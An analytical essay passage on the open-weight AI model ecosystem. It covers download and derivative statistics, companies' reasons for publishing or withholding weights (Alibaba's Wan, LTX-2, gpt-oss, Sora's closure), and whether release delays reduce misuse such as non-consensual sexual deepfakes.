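Later model families overlap more across companies. DeepSeek made four of its six distilled versions of R1 from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama models. Small models have become much more capable since those distilled versions came out in January 2025. In November 2026, Willison was running the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 on a laptop.

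### Counting what people build

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees from the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers who upload a derivative can name the model it came from. For example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct derivatives, five of them fine-tuned models and the rest compressed copies. Only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own, but the whole family came to 147 models over five generations.

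A few families reached nearly 40 generations, but most derivatives stay close to the original. The researchers' counts imply that about 21 per cent of fine-tuned models came from another fine-tuned model, and about 6 per cent were at least one step further from the original. Such chains exist only because people also publish the weights of their derivatives.

The trees are incomplete because they include only the relationships that developers recorded. They also count a model that thousands of people use the same as an adapter for one person's face that nobody else uses. Documentation gets worse from parent to derivative. A derivative's description was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had text marked as automatically generated.

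In 15 per cent of about 320,000 pairs of parent and derivative models, the derivative also had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Laufer and colleagues point out that some of these changes may break the terms of the original licence. A company that builds on such a derivative may not have the rights stated in its licence, so part of this ecosystem is less useful to businesses than they might expect from the number of models.

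#### What downloads measure

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted model downloads. Several of them work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to its internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. After excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads, they had 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Image generators like Stable Diffusion went from less than 1 per cent of downloads to 20 per cent in about a year. Companies' share fell from 69 per cent in the period up to 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while the share of individuals with no listed organisation rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Lvmin Zhang's account, which hosts ControlNet and other image tools, had 4.7 per cent of all downloads over the whole period, slightly more than Meta's main account. The timing suggests that Stable Diffusion contributed a lot to this shift, but its release can't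 be the only cause, because interest in AI was rising generally after ChatGPT.

Many of the most popular accounts now repackage other people's models. In the year to August 2025, three of them made up over 22 per cent of downloads of recent models. The largest, lmstudio-community, supplies compressed models for a desktop program that relies partly on llama.cpp, and another belongs to ComfyUI. Many users therefore wait for a volunteer or small company to convert the weights for their software, which may happen hours or weeks after the original release.

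Download counts overstate use, partly because software often downloads models automatically. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, fetches a small Meta model from 2022 whenever its developers test the program, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Longpre and colleagues count each user at most once a day, but someone who downloads the same file to a newly rented cloud computer every morning is still counted each time. By their preferred measure, the most downloaded item was a small file that finds faces in pictures. An extension for AUTOMATIC1111's program uses this file and downloads it for the user.

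To reduce the automatic traffic in the counts, they ignore downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. This removes a lot of that traffic, but also some real use of older models, and an old model can still count as new if someone uploads it again. Volunteers did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, and the copy came second in the following year's list, just behind DeepSeek-R1.

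Many people who download a model also struggle to use it. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus et al., 2024) examined a sample of several hundred discussions from Hugging Face's forums. The most common problems were understanding how to use a model, training it, and running it with too little memory or too slowly. Only about 9 per cent of all discussions had an answer that the asker had marked as accepted. The sample leaves out people who don't ask for help, so it can't show how many give up, but it does suggest that some people who download models would be better served by an app.

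#### Why API work is harder to see

A fine-tuned model on Hugging Face has a public page with a date and often the name of the model it was built from, but a product that calls an API leaves no such record. The firm that makes the product doesn't have to disclose which model it uses and may switch models without its customers noticing, so nobody can map all the products built on GPT-3. The API provider knows how many requests it receives but publishes totals only when it chooses to.

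This makes open ecosystems look relatively larger than they are. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models account for 80 per cent of use and 95 per cent of revenue. A million derivatives also can't be compared directly with a few hundred API products, since one of those products may serve more people than most of the derivatives put together.

The counts can also understate use. A bank that downloads an open model once and runs it for 100,000 employees adds one download to the total, and anyone who gets an adapter from another website adds none. The counts are good evidence that outsiders have built many kinds of things on open weights, but they don't reliably show how much those things are worth.

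### Why companies give the weights away

Outsiders gain a lot from open weights, but the companies that publish them may stop if they get nothing in return. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) compares openness to outsourcing. A company lets other firms adapt its model to particular industries, and may keep some power over them even though it charges nothing for the model.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, University of Florida economists Jamison and Yu (2026) studied the openness and adoption of 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six marks for its weights, licence, training data, design, and how freely others could fine-tune and run it. They measured adoption by the number of derivatives on Hugging Face each month.

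In one model of the market, a company first decides how open to be, and outside developers then choose what to build on. Openness lets rivals learn from the company's AI model and gives customers less reason to pay, but it also attracts developers. This brings in some revenue quickly, for example from customers who pay the company to host the AI model. Later, the company can use outsiders' training recipes, data and bug reports to improve its next one.

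Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits of opening a model cover less than half of the company's costs, so improvement in later models has to make up the rest. A hundred extra outside developers were associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality of the company's next model, on a scale where the typical model scored 0.17. That is a large effect, but it is based on 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant.

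Jamison and Yu also found that the effect of openness on adoption falls as a model's quality rises. They estimate the effect as 6.453 − 14.923*q*, where *q* is the model's quality score. It is about +3.9 for a typical model (*q* = 0.17), so greater openness brings in more developers. It reaches zero at a score of about 0.43 and is about −2.1 for the best model in the data (*q* = 0.575). They suggest that the best models need such expensive hardware that most developers rent them from a host anyway and gain little from being able to download them.

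The estimate has serious weaknesses. All 95 models had public weights, so the study compares more and less generous forms of open release and cannot show what happens when a company keeps its weights private. Jamison and Yu also inferred the costs of openness from the companies' decisions rather than observing them, assuming that each company had chosen what was best for itself. If Meta published Llama partly to weaken its competitors, Jamison and Yu could have wrongly attributed that part of the decision to an expected improvement in Meta's next model.

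Jamison and Yu's method also has a technical problem. To work out the costs, they assumed that each new adopter was worth 2.5 units to the company in the short term, but when they used those costs to estimate the same quantity, they got 0.03. They tried feeding 0.03 back into the first step, but the results were unstable. The general finding that companies open their models mainly for later benefits is plausible and fits what Meta has said about Llama, but the figure of one half is much less certain.

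If the finding is right, a company that publishes its weights late also loses some of the outside work that could improve its next model. Jamison and Yu note that new generations of models often arrive every six to nine months. When the weights come out six months after the hosted version, outsiders have at most three months to produce anything useful for the next model, and by then the company has probably done most of its training.

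## When promised weights come late or access is withdrawn

Anyone who builds on a model depends on what its owner does next. Hobbyists who train adapters for one version expect to get the weights of the next, and firms that sell products built on an API expect the API to stay available. Since 2025, several companies have failed to meet one of these expectations, most for commercial reasons and one because of a government order.

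### How Alibaba's Wan became a closed model

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, published four versions of its video model Wan 2.1 in February 2025, in sizes of 14 billion and 1.3 billion parameters (Alibaba, 2025). The smaller size needed about eight gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. In May the company added a version for editing video. People had downloaded these models more than 5.4 million times by late July, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba releases Wan2.2 to uplift cinematic video production*.

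Wan 2.2 followed on 28 July 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and which the owner cannot revoke from people who follow its terms. ComfyUI could run the model the same day, as ComfyUI Wiki's *WAN2.2 Open Source Version Released and ComfyUI Native Support in Day 0* (2025) reported. The main version has two networks of about 14 billion parameters each. One sets the layout in the early steps, when the video is still mostly noise, and the other fills in the detail. Since only one runs at a time, each step takes about as much computation as a single 14-billion-parameter model.

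Alibaba's instructions still required a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than any gaming card has. Alibaba published a smaller version for consumer cards, and outside volunteers compressed the large one. One free program ran Wan models on cards with six gigabytes. Other outside developers trained adapters that made the model faster, for example by cutting the steps of noise removal from 40 to 4. Some of the compressed copies became popular. *Wan2.2 Animate 14B GGUF*, a conversion of a character-animation model from the Wan 2.2 family, was downloaded 38,732 times in one month.

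In late September 2025 Alibaba presented Wan 2.5, which made clips twice as long as before, with sound. This time it offered only hosted access. ComfyUI added the model on the same closed terms it uses for other companies' APIs, and its users asked whether a local version was planned. More than 100 developers supported a request for the weights on GitHub, where Alibaba publishes Wan's code. Alibaba did not respond to such requests, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Wan2.5-Preview lets users turn photos and text prompts into videos*.

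The company did not release the weights with the finished version of Wan 2.5, though it was reasonable to hope it would, since it had called the model a preview. Each later version of the main model has also been available only as a hosted service.

| Version | Public access began | Weights | Longest clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | February 2025 | Yes | About 5 seconds |
| Wan 2.2 | July 2025 | Yes | About 5 seconds |
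| Wan 2.5 | September 2025 | No | 10 seconds |
| Wan 2.6 | December 2025 | No | 15 seconds |
| Wan 2.7 | April 2026 | No | 15 seconds |
| Wan 3.0 | August 2026 | No | 30 seconds |

Wan 3.0 entered public trial on 6 August 2026 and launched officially on 24 August. It can turn a slide deck or PDF into a video, which suggests that Alibaba is aiming more at marketing departments than at hobbyists. The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn* lists prices from 5 cents a second at the lowest resolution to 20 cents at the highest. A successor, HappyWan, opened to all users on 8 December with 45-second clips and the same standard prices, according to ifanr's *实测阿里 HappyWan，我终于体会到了 AI 拍大片的快乐* (2026).

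By the usual measure, Alibaba released these models quickly, since paying customers could use each one at or soon after its announcement. Those customers got a new hosted video model every three or four months, while people who needed weights got no new general-purpose model.

#### Why Alibaba changed course

The reasons look commercial. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes how publishing weights had helped Alibaba's cloud business, because developers tried its models for free on their own machines and then rented Alibaba's servers for heavier work. But the company has since set a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and selling access to its best models brings in money more directly. The Next Web reports that quarterly cloud and AI revenue had grown 45 per cent by June 2026, while net profit had fallen 75 per cent because of heavy spending on infrastructure.

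This fits Jamison and Yu's account, in which openness pays off mainly later and a company gives up revenue in the meantime. A firm under pressure to show a return on its spending has less reason to wait. Wan had also already attracted outside developers, although Alibaba may find keeping them harder than attracting them.

Alibaba still publishes language models openly, including the version of Qwen 3.8 that Willison ran on a laptop in November 2026. So the change applies only to particular products, and the company could reverse it.

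### The Wan weights that did appear later

Atlas Cloud's *Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (2026) reports that the highest version number across Alibaba's 33 official Wan pages on Hugging Face and GitHub was 2.2 as of 20 August 2026. Atlas Cloud rents out video models, including closed versions of Wan, so it gains when readers conclude they have to pay. But anyone can repeat the check in a minute, and The Next Web also describes Wan 2.2 as the last main video model that Alibaba released with weights.

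Alibaba did publish more specialised models. Wan-Dancer, from July 2026, turns music and a picture of a person into a dance video of up to a minute. *Wan-Animate-2* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a character in a picture copy the movements of a person in a video. Its weights came out on 7 August, one day after the Wan 3.0 trial began. Both models have the same permissive licence as Wan 2.2.

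These are useful to animators, but they don't replace a general video model. Wan-Animate-2 is also hard to run at home. Wang and colleagues tuned its default settings for eight data-centre chips, and the smallest setup they had tested used two. They still planned to add support for ComfyUI.

The pattern also makes general promises of openness hard to rely on. AI Productivity's *Alibaba Reaffirms Open-Source Commitment for Qwen and Wan Model Lines* says that Alibaba publicly confirmed it would keep opening new versions of both families. The item is unsigned and quotes no statement, so it is weak evidence that Alibaba promised anything. Even if it did, releasing a dance model arguably keeps the promise. Developers planning around such a commitment need to know which model will be released, under what licence and by what date.

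### What Wan's developers did next

Many developers stayed with Wan 2.2. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, lists downloads of the model's most popular versions over 30 days in July 2026: 166,000 for the small version, and 130,000 and 109,000 for the two large ones. These counts include automatic downloads, but they are high for a year-old model with three closed successors. Researchers also kept using it. For example, *SolarWM* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the small version as the base for a model that simulates a changing scene.

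The same article shows how the uncertainty could mislead people. Eight days before the Wan 3.0 trial, it said Wan was likely to stay fully open and advised readers to set aside four to eight data-centre chips to run the new model. Anyone who rented those chips for Wan 3.0 wasted the money. More sensibly, the article also recommended building on Wan 2.2 straight away and not shipping a product that depended on an open licence for Wan 3.0.

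Others could pay for the newer versions. Within days of Wan 2.5's launch, WaveSpeedAI (2025) announced that it was selling access to the model through its own API, so customers didn't have to deal with Alibaba. This is cheap for occasional use. A 30-second clip from Wan 3.0 at the highest resolution costs $6, or $18 if only one attempt in three is good enough to keep. At that rate, a studio that needs 200 finished clips a year pays $3,600, which would also buy a powerful graphics card. The card would produce shorter, silent clips with Wan 2.2, but the studio could make as many attempts as it liked and train its own adapters.

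A third option was to switch to another open model. In December 2024, Tencent, one of Alibaba's main Chinese rivals, had published HunyuanVideo, which had 13 billion parameters and needed about 60 gigabytes of memory for high-definition clips. In November 2025, two months after Wan 2.5 appeared without weights, Tencent published HunyuanVideo 1.5, which had 8.3 billion parameters and could run on a graphics card with 14 gigabytes of memory. That made it practical for many people who had been using Wan. However, Tencent's licence doesn't cover the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, so studios there could download the model but had no right to use it.

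Nobody seems to have counted how many people took each route, and many probably combined them. Someone can, for example, draft a scene with Wan 2.2 at home and pay for a hosted model only for the final version.

Moving to another open model also means giving up a lot of work. An adapter made for one model either doesn't fit the layers of another or fits them but does nothing useful. Many adapters for Wan 2.1 did work at least partly on Wan 2.2 because the two models were so similar, but none would work on HunyuanVideo. A studio with 200 adapters would have to train them all again, which it could do only if it had kept the original pictures and clips.

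Some of that loss would have happened even if Alibaba had released the weights for Wan 3.0, because the model is probably different enough from Wan 2.2 to make the old adapters useless. But people could have used the weights to train new adapters.

### LTX-2, which came late but did come

Lightricks, an Israeli company that makes photo and video apps, announced its video model LTX-2 in October 2025 and opened hosted access straight away. It promised to publish the weights in late November. It released them on 6 January 2026, about six weeks late and 75 days after the announcement.

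Johnson's *LTX-2 Is Now Open Source* says that, after that wait, outsiders received the full weights, a faster distilled version, several example adapters, and the software for training new ones. Wan's users had relied on volunteers for some of these. LTX-2 could also make up to 20 seconds of video with matching sound, which Wan 2.2 could not do. Johnson, who writes for Lightricks, presents the release as a matter of principle, but it also had an obvious business purpose. Alibaba had left a gap three months earlier, and Lightricks was offering Alibaba's users an alternative.

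The company has kept publishing models since. LTX-2.5 came out on 11 August 2026, five days after the closed Wan 3.0 trial began. The new version can produce several connected shots in one go with the same characters and voices. ComfyUI supported it immediately, both as downloadable weights and as hosted models. A developer can therefore start with the API and move to a private copy if the price goes up or the service closes.

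Its licence is more restrictive than Wan 2.2's. Atlas Cloud says that commercial use is free only for organisations with less than $10 million in yearly revenue. This hardly matters to a hobbyist or a small studio. But a company that expects to grow has to allow for a fee it hasn't negotiated, and by the time it reaches the threshold, its whole production process may depend on LTX. Lightricks can't take back the files, but it can demand a fee from its most successful users, a right Alibaba gave up with Wan 2.2.

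The delay was only six weeks and the product was good, but nobody outside the company could be sure of either in December 2025. A developer who had watched Wan close in September had good reason to doubt another company's promise to release the weights of a model it was already selling hosted access to.

### gpt-oss and Llama 4 Behemoth

Two more cases, with opposite outcomes, involve language models. On 31 March 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would publish the weights of a language model in the coming months. In June he postponed the release until later in the summer, saying that the research team had found something worth waiting for. On 11 July, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again without setting another date. He said that OpenAI wanted to run more safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were released.

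OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models on 5 August under the Apache 2.0 licence. Commey's figure of no delay for gpt-oss is correct only if the wait is counted from that day. Outsiders had waited 127 days since Altman's first promise.

The wait probably did developers little harm, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had already published strong language models. Moonshot also released the weights of Kimi K2 on the day of the second postponement. Developers who needed an American model, perhaps because a customer insisted on one, had fewer alternatives. The last postponement had a stated purpose and ended in 25 days, which is roughly what supporters of a safety delay recommend. But it came with neither a release date nor a description of the test results that would end the delay.

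Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth on 5 April 2025, when it published the weights of two smaller Llama 4 models. Behemoth was still in training, but Meta said that it had nearly two trillion parameters and already beat leading closed models on several science and mathematics tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta did not release the weights afterwards.

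Few people could have run Behemoth anyway, because at one byte per weight, the weights alone would fill about 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Outsiders also got part of its value through Maverick, one of the two models Meta did publish, which Behemoth had helped train. The main losers were well-funded laboratories that might have used Behemoth to train small models of their own.

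Behemoth also shows that a delay may have nothing to do with danger. When a company announces a model and then stops giving updates, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is testing the model for safety, trying to make it work or reconsidering whether to release the weights. The chance that the weights will ever arrive is different in each case.

### How much a firm date is worth

As a made-up example, suppose a small studio can afford to build its production process only once in the next year. It can build on an old open model today and earn $4,000 a month, or wait for a better model whose owner has promised to release the weights in two months, and then earn $7,000 a month.

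| What the studio does | What happens | Earnings over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Builds on the old model now | Makes no difference | $48,000 |
| Waits | Weights arrive on time | $70,000 |
| Waits | Weights arrive after six months | $42,000 |
| Waits two months, then gives up | No weights | $40,000 |
| Waits six months, then gives up | No weights | $24,000 |

If the owner either releases the weights on time or clearly refuses at two months, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of getting the weights is above about 27 per cent, because the studio risks $8,000 for a possible gain of $22,000. Suppose instead that weights that don't come on time never come, but the owner says nothing and the studio keeps waiting until month six. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting the weights on time is above 52 per cent.

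A refusal is therefore useful to outsiders, even though it is bad news. Alibaba could have spared people a lot of waiting by saying in September 2025 that it would not publish Wan 2.5. But a company may prefer to stay vague, because developers who hope for a release keep working with its older models instead of moving to a rival's.

The example leaves out the option of building cheaply now and rebuilding later. People who can do that should, and this was sensible advice for Wan's users in July 2026.

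### The closure of Sora

Even a well-funded company can end hosted access entirely. In late March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora. The app and website would close on 26 April and the API on 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. App users had about one month's notice, and API customers had about six months'.

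Video is expensive to generate, and OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding tools, business customers, and a single app combining ChatGPT with its other products. These reasons have nothing to do with misuse or a fault in the model. OpenAI would keep Sora as a research project on models that simulate the physical world, with robotics as the long-term aim.

The phone app had opened at the end of September 2025 alongside a new version of the model, Sora 2. The app lasted less than seven months, which was shorter than the wait for the first Sora to come out in 2024.

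Users could export their videos before the deadlines, after which OpenAI would permanently delete their data. When it set the dates, OpenAI had not decided whether to offer a final chance to export afterwards. But a film-maker who had found a way to get consistent characters out of Sora could keep only the clips and written descriptions, and could no longer generate matching shots.

Six months is enough for most firms to replace an API. Runway, Google, Kuaishou and Alibaba all sold video models, and a product that sends a description and gets back a clip needs only modest changes to use another supplier. Most of the work is testing. Descriptions that worked well with Sora may give poor results elsewhere, prices differ, and a new supplier may forbid things that OpenAI allowed. Switching was harder for firms whose selling point was Sora's particular look.

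OpenAI never published Sora's weights, so volunteers could not keep the service running after the company lost interest. The open projects that set out in 2024 to rebuild Sora were unaffected.

### When a government withdraws a model

API customers also depend on the government of the country where the provider is based. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Access returned on 1 July.

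The interruption lasted 19 days. Cloud companies often promise business customers that a service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, about one-fiftieth of the length of this interruption.

The early timing limited the damage, because few firms could have rebuilt a product around Fable 5 in three days. Any that had could return to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect. The same order would have been much more disruptive a year after launch. Unlike the closure of Sora, the order was outside the developer's control, so customers could not have avoided the risk by choosing a more trustworthy company.

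A government could make it risky for firms under its authority to use downloaded weights, but the files would have kept working through such an order. Whether that is an advantage depends on why the government acted. If a model is dangerous, the ability to withdraw it in a day is the main reason to prefer hosted access, even though the withdrawal caused customers 19 days of trouble.

### What outsiders keep

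| Event | What outsiders kept | What they lost |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba stops publishing the main Wan weights | Wan 2.2 and everything built on it | Later versions to run or modify |
| OpenAI closes Sora's app | Videos they had exported | The ability to make more, and anything left in their accounts |
| OpenAI closes Sora's API | Their own code and customers | The model behind the product |
| US order to Anthropic | Access to its older models | The two newest, for 19 days |

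Downloaded weights become outdated only in comparison with newer models. Wan 2.2 makes the same five-second clips as it did at release, but customers who have seen 30-second clips with speech may no longer pay for them. Someone also has to keep old adapters and workflows working with each new version of ComfyUI, and volunteers tend to lose interest once a better model appears. Users can avoid this maintenance by keeping the old software along with the weights.

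A product built on an API stops working the day access ends, but it is often easier to move to another model because its maker has put most of the work into the parts customers see, which depend little on the underlying model. A studio with hundreds of adapters for Wan 2.2 can't lose access to its tools, but almost nothing it has made will carry over to another model.

Renting an open model reduces both risks. Atlas Cloud sells hosted access to Wan 2.2 at 3 cents a second, and any other company with suitable chips could offer the same model. A small firm without hardware can build on such a service. If the service closes or raises its price, the firm can send the same requests to another host and get the same kind of video, which Sora's customers could not do.

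## Whether delay prevents harm

Outside developers lose something when a company delays a model's release, and they lose more when it never releases the weights. These losses are easier to justify if the delay prevents harm to other people. Three video models that companies opened quickly, and one that OpenAI held back for ten months, provide some evidence about whether it does.

### Marginal risk

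Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. The harm people do with a model is the wrong measure, because they might have done the same harm without it. A chatbot that repeats Wikipedia's article on a virus adds very little risk. The added risk is large for an image generator that anyone can teach to draw a particular classmate, because making such images in Photoshop, which has existed for decades, takes much more skill.

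Kapoor and colleagues' test has six steps. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes how much of the threat exists without open models and what defences are already in place. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models make the threat worse, estimates how easily new defences could cope, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.

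"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a paper from February 2024, found in a preliminary analysis that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk in sexual images of real people made without consent. The finding on sexual images has held up, but the one on software flaws came well before models such as Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking.

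How much harm a delay prevents also depends on what other tools appear while the company waits. Suppose a new video model would lead to 1,000 abusive videos a month that people couldn't otherwise make. A six-month delay would prevent 6,000 of them, or only 2,000 if a rival released an equivalent model after two months. If no rival appeared and the developer spent the six months on safeguards that halved the rate, the safeguards would prevent another 500 videos every month after release. After two years on the market, they would have prevented 12,000 videos, compared with 6,000 from the wait itself.

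Tse and colleagues warn that if releases are judged by marginal risk, small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable on its own. If ten companies each release a model that raises a risk by 10 per cent, the risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level, though each company can truthfully say that it added little. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their test of marginal risk doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

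### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released its video model Seedance 2.0 in China on 12 February 2026. Screen Daily reported that the Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios, accused it of using American copyrighted works "on a massive scale" on its first day. A realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt went viral.

Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony all sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop. Disney called the model a "virtual smash-and-grab", according to ArcaMax. The Motion Picture Association sent its own letter a week after the launch, its first to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* reported that the association wanted a written list of ByteDance's countermeasures by 27 February.

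On 16 March, Caixin confirmed with people close to ByteDance that the company had suspended the global launch of Seedance 2.0 (*ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute*, 2026). According to an AI-generated timeline on the same page, the first restrictions came on 15 February, when an executive said the model would temporarily stop producing realistic faces and protected characters.

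The suspension was short. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a gradual launch for paying users of CapCut, ByteDance's video editor. The launch began in seven countries, including Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico. ByteDance added more of Africa, South America and the Middle East on 25 March, parts of Europe on 28 March and Japan on 31 March. American users got the model on 7 April, 54 days after the Chinese launch.

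The version abroad blocked users from making videos from pictures or clips containing real faces. ByteDance had also added filters against copyrighted characters and an invisible watermark, and had hired an outside firm to look for weaknesses. The Next Web (2026) called the safeguards "substantive, at least on paper". According to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100 countries*, approved businesses using the API could instead choose from more than 10,000 virtual people, or use a real person's face with that person's explicit permission.

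In August, ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association signed an agreement on copyright safeguards, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). ByteDance had already released Seedance 2.5, which included further protections, according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026).

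More time before the Chinese launch could probably have prevented much of this. The main safeguards were evidently feasible, since ByteDance put them in place within about six weeks. ByteDance could also have foreseen the problem, because Disney and Universal had sued Midjourney over the same kind of copying in June 2025. But the legal threats seem to have driven the work on safeguards. If ByteDance had delayed the launch by six weeks without expecting those threats, it might have released the same product in late March.

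### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, the day it announced the model, but with far more protection than ByteDance had at first. The first users needed invitations. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says they could not upload videos or realistic pictures of people, or ask for public figures. Real people could appear only if they agreed through a feature called cameo. Downloaded videos carried a moving watermark and a hidden record of their origin. OpenAI also kept search tools for tracing videos back to Sora, according to its *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

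Before the launch, OpenAI tested its filters with thousands of prompts written to produce forbidden material. The filters caught 99.7 per cent of the unsafe results about self-harm but only 95.1 per cent of those involving violence and gore, the lowest score of the six categories. At that rate, a popular app would let through 4,900 of every 100,000 violent videos people try to make. OpenAI acknowledged that some harmful material might get past its safeguards.

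404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* reported that, from mid-October, accounts on X and TikTok posted AI-generated videos of violence against women and girls. OpenAI had tightened its copyright controls soon after Sora 2's launch, but 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* found that users could still produce Nintendo characters and the likenesses of real people. Within about a week of the launch, half a dozen websites were offering to remove the watermark from Sora 2 videos, according to 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*.

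OpenAI later relaxed some rules. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reported that by March 2026 users could upload pictures of other people if they declared that those people had consented. A dishonest user can easily make a false declaration, so the protection depended on the stricter filters and compulsory watermarks that OpenAI applied to the resulting videos.

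A later launch would have affected each of these problems differently. OpenAI changed the copyright controls so quickly after launch that it could presumably have done so beforehand. More work on the violence filter might have raised its score but made it refuse more harmless requests. It already blocked 3 per cent of the harmless requests in that category. The watermark removers would almost certainly have appeared anyway. Outsiders had little reason to build them until many people were making Sora videos, so a January launch would only have delayed them until then.

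### Wan 2.1

Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.1 in February 2025. Within about 24 hours, hobbyists had shared dozens of pornographic clips made with it, and someone had trained the first sexual adapter, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. Members of a Telegram channel for fake sexual images of real people were already praising the model.

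A year later, people were using Wan for that. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request such images. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 images and videos, and they traced 66.5 per cent of the 8,203 videos to Wan. About 60 per cent of the videos showed people who were not celebrities, often from the requester's social circle.

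Earlier research had put the share of non-celebrities at 4.7 per cent, but the difference is partly because a site that featured heavily in that work allowed only celebrities. Cui and colleagues also used software to tell celebrities from other people, and it classified 88 of 100 images correctly in a check. Even allowing generously for error, a large share of the people in these videos had no public profile.

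#### What a delay would have changed

Delaying Wan would have done little by itself. Tencent had published HunyuanVideo in December 2024, and it was already popular in the Telegram channel, so a six-month delay would have left the same people with a slightly worse tool. Wan's marginal contribution was its better handling of complicated movement, which they praised. That contribution may have been substantial, given how thoroughly Wan took over, but the 66.5 per cent share doesn't measure it, because some of those videos would have been made without Wan.

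Alibaba could have used extra time to change Wan itself. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, examined Wan and nine other popular open-weight video models and found that none of the developers had reported a staged release. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on removing sexual material from the training data. Wan still accounted for 40 per cent of the search results for the ten models on sexual Reddit forums, compared with 16 per cent on ordinary ones.

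Stability AI had tried stricter filtering with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues searched for three sexual terms on Civitai, the main site for sharing altered image and video models, and got 128 results for version 2, more than 179,000 for the first version, and 300,000 for SDXL, a later model for which Stability AI appears to have dropped the strict filter. This is good evidence that filtering makes a model less useful for sexual images, but much weaker evidence that it reduces the number of such images, because people who disliked version 2 kept using the first version, which they already had.

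Kamachee and colleagues call this objection the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They cite a study of online piracy, which found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though determined people could still find the copies. Many people who make fake sexual images are teenagers with little technical skill, so a little extra difficulty might deter them.

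The argument that obstacles prevent harm is convincing for a boy who has to install the software himself, but less so for 4chan, where he can ask a stranger to do it. Cui and colleagues found that a small group of experienced producers fulfilled requests and taught newcomers, and that the busiest had made 780 items. Obstacles that stop most individuals may not stop such a group.

Restrictions on model-sharing sites have a similar limit. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite complaints. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had counted many more, over 34,000 downloadable image models and adapters for depicting identifiable people.

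A company can't filter what downloaded copies of its model produce, so a developer that delays open weights for safety has to spend the time on the training data and the weights themselves. Tse and colleagues consider filtered training data one of the most durable defences, whereas further training on a few harmful examples can undo the safety training a model receives later. Kamachee and colleagues describe a newer method that made image models resist up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual material while still letting them learn from harmless pictures. Someone willing to train for longer might still succeed, but fewer people would try.

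### What a developer can correct after release

| Model | First trouble | What the developer did afterwards | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (hosted) | First day | Restricted faces and characters, suspended the global launch | Clips already online |
| Sora 2 (hosted) | Within days | Tightened copyright controls, changed the rules on uploads, later closed the app | Clips already online, other people's watermark removers |
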